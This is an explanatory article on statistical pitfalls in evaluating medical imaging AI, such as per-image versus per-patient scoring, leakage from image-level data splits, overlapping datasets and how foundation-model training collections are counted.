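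*Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) compares the errors of segmentation models on 977 heart-scan slices from 50 patients. It notes that averaging each patient's slices before comparing models estimates a different quantity from comparing the models slice by slice, even when the slice-by-slice analysis accounts for the grouping of slices by patient.

**Resampling whole patients.** The cluster bootstrap keeps every image and makes no assumption about ρ. It works as follows:

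1. From a test set of, say, 300 patients, draw 300 patients at random, putting each one back after drawing. Some patients will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all the images of each drawn patient, as many times as that patient was drawn.
3. Calculate the score on this new set.
4. Repeat 1,000 or 2,000 times and sort the scores. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

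An ordinary bootstrap draws images one at a time, which separates images from the same patient and loses the correlation between them. Ying and colleagues instead group people by how many eyes they contributed and how many of those were diseased, then draw people within each group, so that every new set has the same mix. To compare two models, Antonijevic and Vidakovic score both on the same 2,000 draws of patients and take the difference in scores each time. An unusually easy draw raises both models' scores, so its effect largely cancels out in the difference.

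To test how much this matters, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among patients, keeping all of a patient's images together, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test should then find a significant difference about 5% of the time. For the false positive rate, resampling patients found one in 5.2% of tests and counting images found one in 52%. For sensitivity the rates were 6.5% and 20.7%, and for AUROC 6.2% and 13.3%.

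**Models that allow for patients.** A random-effects model, also called a mixed-effects model, gives each patient their own tendency to be easy or hard for the software and estimates how widely that tendency varies. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) estimate the overall rate without modelling these tendencies, then work out its uncertainty from how far each patient's results, taken as a group, depart from it. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012), a tutorial for radiologists, presents both methods and a direct adjustment of the variance.

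These methods can fail without warning. Ying and colleagues caution that the GEE functions in R, a common statistics program, need the data sorted by patient. If the data for a person's two eyes are not next to each other in the file, R analyses the eyes as independent.

With two eyes per person, correcting for the correlation between them makes a modest difference. In the study of premature babies, Ying and colleagues' interval for sensitivity was 22.4 points wide when they ignored the correlation, 23.2 with GEE and 23.9 with the cluster bootstrap. With dozens of slices per patient, the correction can be several times larger. Some recent imaging studies use more than one method. For example, *Segment-Level Evaluability of Dedicated Non-ECG-Gated Coronary CT Angiography* uses the cluster bootstrap for simple percentages and GEE to study what makes parts of the heart's arteries unreadable.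 Other studies make no correction. *Characteristics of Study Design and Statistical Analysis in OCT-Based Studies of Neurodegeneration*, a review of studies using retinal scans, counts 53 that analysed both eyes as separate cases, 15 of which (28%) made no correction. Of the 38 that did, 21 used GEE and 13 used a mixed-effects model.

### The unit changes the score itself

Whether a study analyses results by image or by patient affects the score as well as its margin of error. Yasaka, Hatano and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of deep learning on radiologists’ and radiology residents’ performance*, tested a model that detects oesophageal cancer on CT, using 3,133 slices from 50 patients. The AUROC was 0.95 per slice and 0.98 per patient. Each patient's score was the highest among their slices, so one high-scoring slice was enough to identify a patient with cancer. In the slice analysis, every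 slice on which the model missed the tumour counted against it. The model found 213 of the 245 slices that showed cancer (87%) and 24 of the 25 patients who had it (96%).

These two sensitivities are much closer in precision than you would expect from the counts. The margin is about ±4 points if the 245 slices are treated as independent, but about ±10 if slices from the same patient have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. For 24 patients out of 25, an exact interval runs from 80% to 99.9%.

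Yasaka and colleagues also tested whether the model helped doctors. In the slice analysis, the AUROCs of all three trainee radiologists improved significantly when they could see the model's output. In the patient analysis, their AUROCs rose by at least as much in most cases, reaching 1.00 for all three, but none of the improvements was significant. The study used DeLong's test, which assumes independent cases, as Antonijevic and Vidakovic point out, and would therefore understate the uncertainty in the slice analysis. The evidence that the model helps trainees is thus weaker than it appears from the slice results. But with only 50 patients and AUROCs already near the maximum, the patient analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

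Measuring accuracy per patient instead of per part usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity (the share of healthy cases that a test correctly clears), because each extra part is another chance for the test to flag the patient. *Diagnostic accuracy of low-radiation coronary computed tomography angiography*, a study of narrowed heart arteries, gives results at three levels.

| Study | Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
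|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostic accuracy of low-radiation coronary computed tomography angiography* | Artery segment | 86.4% | 96.1% |
| | Artery | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| | Patient | 100% | 83.3% |
| Ying and colleagues | Eye | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| | Infant | 96.6% | 85.9% |
| Yasaka and colleagues | CT slice | 87% | 92% |
| | Patient | 96% | 96% |

The CT study of oesophageal cancer is the exception, because its specificity was higher per patient than per slice. Each patient had 63 slices, and the specificity per slice was 92%. If errors were independent, nearly everyone without cancer would have had at least one false alarm, but 24 of the 25 people without cancer had none. Either the false alarms were concentrated in a few people, which would mean a high ρ, or the patient analysis used a higher cut-off score.

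A patient-level result can also hide errors. In the eye study, three babies had disease only in the left eye, but the readers flagged only the right. Each baby adds a miss and a false alarm to a count by eye, but a patient-level count treats all three as successes because each baby would have gone to a specialist anyway.

Scoring per patient instead of per image can raise or lower the AUROC. In Antonijevic and Vidakovic's study of contrast-enhanced mammograms, typically eight per patient, it raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.834 for separating normal from malignant cases, but lowered it from 0.698 to 0.648 for separating normal from abnormal cases of any kind. These patient scores were averages over all of a patient's images. Using the highest image score instead, with the same model and images, raised the normal-versus-malignant AUROC to 0.883. Across their comparisons, the way image scores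 were combined changed the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07, so two papers that both report a "patient-level AUROC" may not be comparable. Genders and colleagues advise choosing the level that matches the clinical decision. For example, a surgeon needs results per artery to know which one is narrowed, while a screening programme needs results per patient to know whom to call back.

### One photograph per person

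Kanemeier, Ergün and colleagues (2026), in *Automated measurement of Little's Irregularity Index on intraoral photographs*, designed their test to avoid this problem by using one image per patient. Their model measures how crooked the lower front teeth are. They calculated beforehand that they needed at least 56 images to test its agreement with manual measurement, and used 60 images from 60 patients. They also compared the measurements tooth by tooth, but presented this analysis as purely descriptive because the teeth in one photograph are not independent.

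The test was small but large enough to give an answer. They had decided beforehand that the model's measurements should fall within 2 mm of the manual ones, and the differences ranged from about −1.4 to 3.5 mm, so they concluded that it could not replace manual measurement. Its 60 photographs are fewer than 2% of the number of slices in the oesophageal study. Yet at ρ = 0.9, those 3,133 slices have an effective sample size of about 55. (The dental paper reports intraclass correlations of 0.81 and 0.86, but these measure how consistently one examiner marked the same photographs three months apart, and would be the wrong ρ for a design effect.)

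For development, Kanemeier and colleagues used 281 photographs of 100 other patients, taken at different stages of treatment. A study can reasonably use several photographs per person to build a model and one per person to test it, because the design effect describes the precision of a test result, not how much a model learns from a second photograph. That photograph may show the same teeth in new positions or with braces fitted.

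## What goes wrong when images are not tied to patients

Kanemeier and colleagues could safely develop their dental model on several photographs per person because they tested it on other people. Developers who don't know which images belong to whom can't make sure they test on different people. If images of the same person are in both the training and the test data, the test no longer measures how the model performs on new people, so both the score and its margin of error are misleading.

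Overlap arises mainly when developers split a dataset image by image or combine datasets that share patients.

### How overlap inflates a score

If 200 people each have a brain scan of 50 slices, and developers randomly assign 80% of the 10,000 slices to training and the rest to testing, each person will have about 40 slices in the training data and ten in the test data. Slices of one head look much alike and have the same diagnosis, so a model can score well without learning anything about the disease, by matching a test slice to similar training slices and giving the same answer. This is data leakage, because information about the test cases has reached the model during training.

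Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, took MRI scans of 200 people and randomly labelled each person as having Alzheimer's disease or being healthy. Because the labels were random, no model could do much better than 50% on new people. With a patient-level split, three neural networks averaged 51%. With an image-level split of the same slices, they averaged 95%, because they had learned which label went with which person.

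The researchers then ran the same comparison with the true diagnoses. For Alzheimer's disease, again with 200 people, accuracy was 67% with the patient-level split and 97% with the image-level split. For newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease, accuracy was 48% with the patient-level split, which means the networks could not detect the disease, and 95% with the image-level split.

When the data were reduced to 34 people, accuracy for Alzheimer's disease fell to 55% on new people, as one would expect with less to learn from, but rose to 99% with the image-level split, probably because 34 heads are easier to tell apart than 200. A study that splits by image can therefore look better because it has fewer patients.

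These gaps may be larger than a more careful developer would see. In many of the runs, the networks scored close to 100% on their own training data, a sign of overfitting, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing it might have raised the patient-level scores. Their abstract also gives a gap of 55 points for a 34-person Parkinson's dataset, but that is the result for one network, and the average over all three is 46.

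Yagis and colleagues list nine earlier studies of Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment that clearly had this kind of leakage, with accuracies from 90% to 99.9%. One of these studies reported 96% on scans from 200 people. Using the same scans, Yagis and colleagues reached about 97% when they split the data by image and 66% when they split it by patient.

*Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a failed attempt to reproduce a study that had reported up to 99.99% accuracy in telling stages of Alzheimer's disease apart on functional MRI. Scores were much lower when the team split the data by person. Splitting by slice raised the median accuracy to 84%, still well below the original result. Leakage may explain part of that result, but this experiment does not prove this.

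Image-level splits are still common. In the review of surgical-video studies, 29.8% of studies split their data by frame. About 31% of the studies reviewed in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* used slices or patches of scans, and few of those with the usual type of network reported keeping each person's data together.

### The same test in tumours, eyes and heartbeats

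Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. They trained four networks with both an image-level and a patient-level split. Each part of the data had the same number of slices of each tumour type under both splits, so data size and tumour mix could not explain a difference in results. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three tumour types, was 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher with the image-level split. This gap is smaller than in the Alzheimer's results, but the error rate for one network, ResNet50, was 1.8% with the image-level split and 6.1% with the patient-level split. A reader who saw only the image-level result would believe that the model made less than a third of its real errors.

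The study also tested whether the networks were recognising patients. The researchers kept the test slices fixed and added to the training data either other slices from the test patients or the same number of slices from other people with the same tumour type. For ResNet50, the test patients' own slices raised balanced accuracy by 5.9 points in one part of the data and by 0.2 in another. Adding slices for more of the test patients did not consistently increase the effect. The networks may have used the patient's anatomy, the position of the tumour or the look of images from a particular scanner, and the experiment cannot separate these.

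In eye imaging, the same problem arises when one of a patient's eyes is in the training data and the other is in the test data. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, trained one model on a split by photograph and another on a split by patient, then tested both on the same eyes. When the first model had trained on the patient's other eye, it had the higher AUROC (0.925 against 0.913). On 276 eyes from patients neither model had seen, this advantage disappeared (0.911 against 0.915), so the extra 0.012 must have come from the other eye. The gain appeared in all three repeats, but it was not statistically significant in the only one they tested for significance.

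An ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can contain thousands of heartbeats from one person. The MIT-BIH database, widely used to test software that classifies heartbeats, has 109,494 beats from 48 recordings. According to *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025), De Chazal and colleagues proposed splitting it by patient because software in a clinic has to work on patients it wasn't trained on. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compared that split with a random split of beats, using an older network. The network detected 9.7% of abnormal beats from the heart's upper chambers when the data were split by patient and 90.0% when they were split by beat. These beats make up only 2.5% of the database, so overall accuracy could hide most of the difference.

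| Study | Task | Measure | Image-level split | Patient-level split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagis and colleagues | Random labels, 200 people | Accuracy | 95% | 51% |
| | Alzheimer's disease, 200 people | Accuracy | 97% | 67% |
| | Alzheimer's disease, 34 people | Accuracy | 99% | 55% |
| | Parkinson's disease, 200 people | Accuracy | 95% | 48% |
| Li and Oluwadare | Brain tumour type (ResNet50) | Balanced accuracy | 98.2% | 93.9% |
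| Ullah and colleagues | Eye diseases, other eye in training | AUROC | 0.925 | 0.913 |
| *DeepArrhythmia* | Abnormal upper-chamber beats | Share detected | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| | Fusion beats, a rare mixed type | Share detected | 87.5% | 0.5% |

Splitting a dataset by image instead of by patient inflates scores most on hard tasks, where a near-perfect score would be most impressive. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that scores 94% with a patient-level split can gain at most six points. A network also probably relies less on recognising patients when the disease is plainly visible, as most brain tumours are.

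Even simple models can score higher when images from the same person appear in both the training and test data. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia. Splitting the images at random instead of by person raised the AUROC by about 0.04 for two classifiers that used fixed image features. These classifiers have little capacity to memorise a person's cells, so a full neural network might gain more.

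Some developers train on earlier scans and test on later ones, but this can still put the same patient in both groups. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) gives this overlap as a reason to split by patient, since the anatomy in a 3D scan can identify a person much as a fingerprint does.

### Recognising the hospital

Even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets, a model may still recognise which hospital an image came from. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, studied models that answer questions about pathology slides. Most public data for these models comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), whose slide codes identify both the patient and the hospital. In the WSI-VQA benchmark, the training and test sets have no patients in common, but every hospital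 in the test set also supplied training data.

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the hospital from the numerical features that two existing AI models extract from a slide. Its AUROC was 0.96 with one model's features and 0.98 with the other's. If one hospital treats more patients with a given cancer, recognising its slides helps in guessing the diagnosis.

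They also found patient overlap in another benchmark, WSI-Bench, where 83% of the test patients were in the training data. To see how overlap affects scores, they ran a published model on a third test set and compared patients from its training data with other patients. In four subsets of the questions, accuracy was 3.4 to 7.5 points higher for patients from the training data. But the largest gap is based on 14 questions about the other patients, and one more correct answer would have almost closed it. Zhang and colleagues report a stronger result from Bussola and colleagues, who found scores up to 41 points too high when tiles from one patient were in both training and validation data.

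The problem is worst when patients and healthy people come from different places. DeepBeat, a dataset for detecting an irregular heart rhythm from the pulse, has more than 500,000 recorded segments from 175 people. All the segments with the irregular rhythm came from patients attending for a clinical procedure, and all the others came from volunteers taking an exercise test, according to *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (2025). A model could tell the two groups apart by their equipment or heart rate, even if the data were split by patient.

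### Collections that contain their own sources

A new dataset may contain older ones, as some of the abdominal CT datasets do. Researchers may then treat the new dataset and one of its sources as independent.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, checked three popular brain-tumour datasets. The largest, Nickparvar, has 7,023 images from three older sources. One of these is SARTAJ, a set of 3,264 images that researchers also use on its own. Vangala and colleagues found 2,705 of the SARTAJ images (83%) in Nickparvar. The two published sizes add up to 10,287 images, but at most 7,582 of them are distinct. A study that trains on Nickparvar and presents SARTAJ as external validation is testing mostly on its own training images.

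The Nickparvar dataset has far fewer patients than images. One of its sources is a collection of images from 233 patients, which Li and Oluwadare used. The copies in Nickparvar have no patient identifiers, but Vangala and colleagues matched 201 of its 1,600 test images to originals that have them. For 192 of those 201 images, the training data included another slice from the same patient.

Nickparvar's test set also includes 460 images (29%) with a near-identical copy in its training set. Vangala and colleagues expected scores to fall once they removed these images, but the average balanced accuracy of the nine networks they trained rose by 0.009. The copied images may have been no easier than the others, or the networks may not have trained long enough to memorise individual images.

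That result does not mean that overlap is harmless, because the test images left after copies were removed could still show patients from the training data. Li and Oluwadare found no identical images in their collection, yet splitting it by patient lowered the scores by three to five points. Even after removing copies, developers need to keep training and test patients separate to learn how the model will do on new people.

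Merging datasets can also link the diagnosis to the source. In Nickparvar, the images without a tumour come from a different source than those with one. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model only on file properties, such as size, dimensions and compression settings, and it separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best network, which used the images, reached 0.989. Networks do not receive the file properties, but differences in how each source processed its images can leave traces in the pixels.

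Early COVID-19 research had similar problems. In 2021, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 415 studies of AI for chest X-rays and CT and judged none good enough for clinical use. According to Zhang and colleagues, duplicated patients and weak external validation were two of the most common faults in the reviewed studies.

### Data of unknown origin

Even when the number of people in a dataset is reported, the data can be unreliable if nobody can establish who those people were. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, by Gibson, White and colleagues, examined two large Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Researchers use them to build models that predict who will fall ill. Both contain tables of patient characteristics, not images. According to QUT (2026), the lead researcher's university, both scored zero on nine items about the origin of data in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting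 checklist for prediction models.

Researchers in 32 countries had used the datasets for 125 published models, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Three of the models had probably been used in clinical practice, and a patent for a medical device cited one. Journals have since retracted seven articles based on the data. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that Gibson noticed the problem while looking for data for a doctorate, after finding no information on where these datasets came from. The team suspects that thousands of papers using other online repositories may have the same flaw.

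Each row in such a table should represent one person, but without a known source nobody can check that the people exist or that no one appears twice. The same questions remain for the Kaggle collections of eye photographs that give no patient count.

### Finding overlap without patient identifiers

The simplest check is hashing, in which a program calculates a short code from the contents of each file. Identical files get identical codes, so comparing the codes finds exact copies quickly. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) did this for 128 public datasets of signals recorded over time and other sequences, from medicine and many other fields. In 17 of them, at least one test sequence was an exact copy of a training sequence. In another 24, the training and test sets shared a source, such as the same person, but had no identical sequences. Hashing cannot detect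 this, so the researchers had to work it out from documentation and the data. For 65 datasets, about half, there was too little information to tell.

Any change to a file, even saving it again at a different quality, changes its hash. Comparing hashes finds no files in common between Nickparvar's training and test sets, despite the 460 near-identical pairs.

A search for near-duplicates compares the images themselves. Vangala and colleagues shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, adjusted for overall brightness and contrast, and calculated the correlation between each test image and each training image. They counted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.98 as duplicates. Raising the threshold to 0.995 reduced the count only from 460 to 432, which suggests that most were true copies. The method flagged no pairs in a set of chest X-rays known to have no duplicates.

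That second check is important because a more common tool, the perceptual hash, wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in the same clean set. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look similar, and chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in the same position, so they look nearly identical in a coarse comparison.

Even an accurate search for near-duplicates misses dissimilar images of the same patient. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) splits its data by patient where it has identifiers and elsewhere keeps groups of near-identical images together. The paper acknowledges that two dissimilar images of one patient could still be on opposite sides of the split, so it repeats an analysis without the test cases that most resembled a training image.

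*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, used a large ECG collection with no patient identifiers and treated every recording as a different person. The researchers searched for near-duplicates among the recordings with the condition and found none that mattered. They argue that two recordings of one patient would look almost the same in the part of the heartbeat their software reads, so the search would have found any harmful pair. That is reasonable if the software reads only that part, but a model can use parts of the data its developers did not intend. Li and Oluwadare's networks, for example, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.93 when the tumour was hidden.

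A re-identification model, trained on images of known people, could in principle find pairs of images from the same patient that a near-duplicate search misses. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple one on the features of TCGA slides. Its top prediction was the correct patient for 20% of slides, 65 times the rate expected by chance. Such a model also needs training data with patient identifiers, which most of these collections lack.

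Recorded patient codes can also be wrong. Some of the 233 codes in the brain-tumour collection differ only in their final letter. If each such group of codes belongs to one person, there are 209 patients, and a split by code would have left some of them on both sides of the split. Li and Oluwadare asked the dataset's creator, who advised treating the codes as 233 people, but the original scanner files were not available to confirm this.

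### What external validation can repair

External validation gives a fair score if the outside patients are new to the model. Albzour held out 28 people, and the best network had an AUROC of 0.882 on their cells. It correctly identified only 67% of the normal cells. Other researchers have reported scores above 97% on the same dataset, but with a different measure.

Before calling a dataset external, developers need to check that it shares no images with the data used to build their model. For example, removing images that also appear in the Nickparvar brain-tumour dataset cuts two other brain-tumour datasets, SARTAJ from 3,264 images to 559 and Navoneel from 253 to 130. Results from such small sets have a wide margin of error.

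A drop in a model's score on outside data does not show how much leakage there was. *DeepArrhythmia* trained a model on MIT-BIH with a patient-level split. The model scored 0.95 out of 1 on new MIT-BIH patients but 0.55 on two other ECG collections. Patient overlap did not cause that drop. The collections differ in equipment, electrode placement and mix of heartbeats. Chest X-ray collections also differ this much. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model to tell which of the large public datasets an image came from, and it was right almost every time. Their disease-detection models, trained on one dataset, did much worse on the others.

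External validation also comes too late to correct choices that developers made using leaky data. ResNet50's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.3 percentage points with the image-level split and 3.2 with the patient-level split. A developer who saw the first figure would trust the model's probabilities and might use them to set the cut-off for a positive result. A good external test would show that the probabilities are unreliable for new patients, but choosing a better cut-off would require data from patients the model had not trained on.

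## How large training collections are counted and what their size does for performance

Confusing images with patients also makes it hard to judge how much training data a model needs. The largest training collections in medical AI are used to train foundation models, which learn from a broad pool of images before developers adapt them to many tasks. Most of this training is self-supervised, meaning the model learns from the images alone, for example by filling in hidden parts. Because the images don't need labels, a collection can grow to billions of image pieces from a few tens of thousands of people.

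### When one scan counts as ten slices

Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology*, reviewed 67 studies and sorted their datasets by size, generally counting flat images in slices and 3D data in scans. They classed datasets as small below 100,000 slices or 10,000 scans, and as large above a million slices or 100,000 scans. Both cutoffs therefore equate one scan with ten slices.

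The reviewers point out that a 3D scan holds much more information than a flat image. But most scans have far more than ten slices. The head CT scans described earlier have about 180 each, so a dataset of 9,000 scans would be small if counted by scan but large if counted by slice, at 1.6 million. A factor of ten between scans and images could still be reasonable if it accounts for the similarity between slices, since 180 slices give about the same precision as ten independent ones when the correlation between slices (ρ) is 0.1. That calculation applies to test results, though, and nobody has shown that the same reduction applies to training.

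The convention fails in the other direction for X-rays, which the reviewers also count as slices. At PadChest's average of 2.37 images per patient, 100,000 chest X-rays would come from about 42,000 people. At CT-RATE's 1.2 scans per patient, 10,000 CT scans would come from about 8,300. Both collections are on the same size boundary, but the X-ray collection has about five times as many people.

The choice of unit can change a study's size category. The review's table lists BrainMass, a model for functional MRI (which records brain activity over time), with 64,584 "slices", but the review's text groups it with the scan-based datasets. The collection is small if the number refers to slices and medium if it refers to scans. MA-SAM, the only study with a size given in people (932 subjects), is in none of the size groups. Two other studies each list 57,621 brain MRI scans from a single centre,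 probably the same collection.

### Slides against tiles

In pathology, which of two collections is larger can depend on whether slides or image tiles are counted. Campanella, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Pathology at Health System Scale*, used 423,563 slides from 76,794 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, or 5.5 slides per patient. They cut the slides into about 3 billion tiles, roughly 39,000 per patient. They compare their collection with that of an earlier model, Virchow, whose developers sampled 381 million tiles from almost 1.5 million slides. Virchow's collection has about 3.5 times as many slides as Mount Sinai's but only about an eighth as many tiles.

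The number of tiles in a training collection depends mostly on how the developers sample the slides. Aben, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large-Scale Training of Pathology Foundation Models*, calculate that a slide of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels can supply up to 10 billion different tiles if each may start at any pixel. Without overlap, the same slide holds about 150,000 tiles of the size they use. The rest overlap these and show the same tissue, shifted slightly.

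Three projects that use almost the same slides from the public TCGA collection report very different numbers of tiles. *Nanopath* (2026) provides 4 million tiles from 11,368 slides, and *OpenMidnight* (2026) uses about 25 million from about 12,000. In *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*, Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025) drew 384 million tiles from 12,000 slides to train their model, Midnight-12k. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the 384 million are draws made during training, not unique tiles.

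The unit can also change what a collection appears to contain. *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (Verma, Kandoi and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroFM, a model for brain tissue trained on 585,657 slides. Only 23,144 of these slides come from the brain-tissue collections, but the developers took 800 million of the 1 billion training tiles from them. The brain collections therefore make up 4% of the training data when counted in slides and 80% when counted in tiles.

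A headline total can also exceed the number of images used to train a particular model. Campanella and colleagues scheduled 3.25 billion tiles for one model and 1.6 billion for another. The model with 1.6 billion did better on all six clinical tasks, so crediting its performance to "three billion images" nearly doubles the number it was trained on. The two models also used different training methods, which is a more likely explanation for the difference in performance than the number of tiles.

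### Counts for current models

The table below lists models with the counts given by the source in the last column. A dash means the source gives no such number, though the model's own paper may. "Images" covers X-rays, ultrasound pictures and slices.

| Model or collection | Patients | Slides or scans | Tiles or images | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pathology** | | | | |
| Mount Sinai models | 76,794 | 423,563 slides | About 3 billion | Campanella and colleagues |
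| UNI | – | 100,000 slides | 100 million | Verma and colleagues |
| UNI2 | – | 350,000 slides | 200 million | Verma and colleagues |
| Virchow | – | 1.5 million slides | 381 million | Campanella and colleagues |
| Virchow2 | – | 3.1 million slides | 1.7 billion | Verma and colleagues |
| Prov-GigaPath | – | 171,000 slides | 1.3 billion | Verma and colleagues |
| Hibou | – (306,400 cases) | 1.14 million slides | – | Karasikov and colleagues |
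| NeuroFM | – | 585,657 slides | 1 billion | Verma and colleagues |
| Midnight-12k | – | 12,000 slides | 384 million draws | Karasikov and colleagues |
| Midnight-92k | 10,141 for 80,000 of the slides | 92,000 slides | 384 million draws | Karasikov and colleagues |
| OpenMidnight | – | 12,000 slides | 25 million | *OpenMidnight* |
| **Radiology** | | | | |
| CT-RATE, the data behind CT-CLIP | 21,304 | 25,692 scans | 14.3 million | Hamamci and colleagues |
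| VoCo (CT) | – | 160,000 scans | – | Vergara-Richart and colleagues |
| LCTfound (lung CT) | – | 105,184 scans | – | Vergara-Richart and colleagues |
| BrainSegFounder (brain MRI) | – | 82,800 scans | – | Vergara-Richart and colleagues |
| Unnamed heart MRI model | – | – | 36 million | Vergara-Richart and colleagues |
| USFM (ultrasound) | – | – | 2.2 million | Vergara-Richart and colleagues |
| CheXFound (chest X-ray) | – | – | 987,733 | Vergara-Richart and colleagues |
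| MA-SAM (CT, MRI and video) | 932 | – | – | Vergara-Richart and colleagues |

The patient cells for radiology are empty because the reviewers recorded slices, scans or cases for each study and did not look for patient numbers separately. The table therefore can't show how often the studies themselves left out patient numbers. Case counts are not a substitute, since the Mount Sinai slides come from 88,035 cases, 15% more than the number of patients.

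Training set sizes also vary when one paper cites them from another. Verma and colleagues give Virchow about 2 billion tiles, five times the number in the table. Karasikov and colleagues list 12,000 slides for the pathology model Phikon and 36,000 for Lunit, while Campanella and colleagues list 6,093 for Phikon and 20,994 for Lunit. Some of these differences may come from different versions of a model, or from counting draws in one place and stored tiles in another.

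### Changing slides and tiles separately

Developers usually add slides and tiles at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which helped. To separate the two, Aben and colleagues repeatedly trained a small network on tiles from a collection of about 10,000 TCGA slides, drawing about 128 million tiles in every run. In some runs they reduced the number of slides, to as few as 108. In others they kept all the slides available but limited the number of distinct tiles, to as few as 1,000, and reused them.

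To test each network, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output. Four of the five tests use images from outside TCGA: breast tissue (BACH), bowel tissue (CRC), bowel polyps (MHIST) and lymph nodes that may contain breast cancer (PCam). In the fifth, the classifier predicts from TCGA tiles whether a tumour has a damaged TP53 gene. The scores are balanced accuracies in percent.

| Slides available | Distinct tiles | BACH | CRC | MHIST | PCam | TP53 |
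|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0 | 41.0 | 68.9 | 50.0 | 72.8 | 50.0 |
| 108 (1%) | About 128 million | 66.8 | 90.8 | 73.1 | 87.1 | 56.0 |
| 10% | About 128 million | 66.2 | 92.8 | 71.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| 30% | About 128 million | 73.3 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 89.7 | 61.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 66.1 | 92.7 | 77.5 | 84.6 | 52.9 |
| All | 100,000 | 64.4 | 93.8 | 79.0 | 86.4 | 57.3 |
| All | 1 million | 68.3 | 92.6 | 74.3 | 89.8 | 61.1 |
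| All | About 128 million | 72.3 | 92.7 | 75.2 | 89.9 | 62.1 |

A million tiles spread over all the slides gave better results on all five tests than 128 million tiles from 108 slides. That is not surprising, since each of the 108 slides supplied about 1.2 million tiles, which must overlap heavily. But with the slides unchanged, increasing the number of tiles from 1,000 to 128 million raised the score by 5.3 points on PCam and 9.2 on TP53. Most of that gain came within the first million tiles, or about 100 per slide.

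Adding slides also had diminishing returns. On every test, the network trained on 30% of the slides scored within about a point of the one trained on all of them. This may be partly because the network was too small to use more data.

The scores are also noisy. The BACH test set has only 132 images, and the score on it fell from 69.9 to 64.4 when the number of tiles rose from 10,000 to 100,000, which cannot be a real effect of more data. Aben and colleagues also sampled slides rather than patients, so the experiment doesn't show how a second slide from the same patient affects performance.

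Karasikov and colleagues ran a similar check on a much larger network, with 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Midnight-12k scored 0.763 on average over 13 tests. Limiting it to 100 million distinct tiles, about a quarter of the usual number of draws, lowered the average only to 0.757. Limiting it to about 1,000 slides lowered performance more, to about 0.90 on PCam against 0.931 for the full model. The 1,000-slide result came after half the usual amount of training, which may explain some of the gap. But the small network lost only 1.2 points on PCam from the same cut in slides, which suggests that larger networks need more slides.

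### Comparing finished models

Midnight-12k nearly matched Virchow2's score of 0.766 after training on 258 times fewer slides. But by Verma and colleagues' count, Virchow2 trained on 1.7 billion tiles, only 4.4 times as many as Midnight-12k. The result is therefore strong evidence that developers don't need millions of slides, but weaker evidence that they can do without hundreds of millions of tiles.

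How closely slide counts track performance depends on which models are compared. Karasikov and colleagues tested nine models from other teams, and the rank correlation between these models' slide counts and average scores is 0.78, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Adding three models from Karasikov's own company, including Midnight-12k, lowers the correlation to 0.31. The teams with the most slides often also had larger networks and newer methods, so the number of slides may explain little of even the 0.78 correlation. The company also chose the tests on which its own models did well.

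An independent comparison also has exceptions to the rule that more slides are better. *From Patches to Patients* (Boutaj, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) ranked 19 pathology models on 16 tile tests and 42 whole-slide tests. UNI, trained on 100,000 slides, came sixth on the tile tests, and Virchow, trained on 1.5 million, came ninth. On the whole-slide tests, with a method that learns how much weight to give each tile, UNI came fourth and Virchow 17th.

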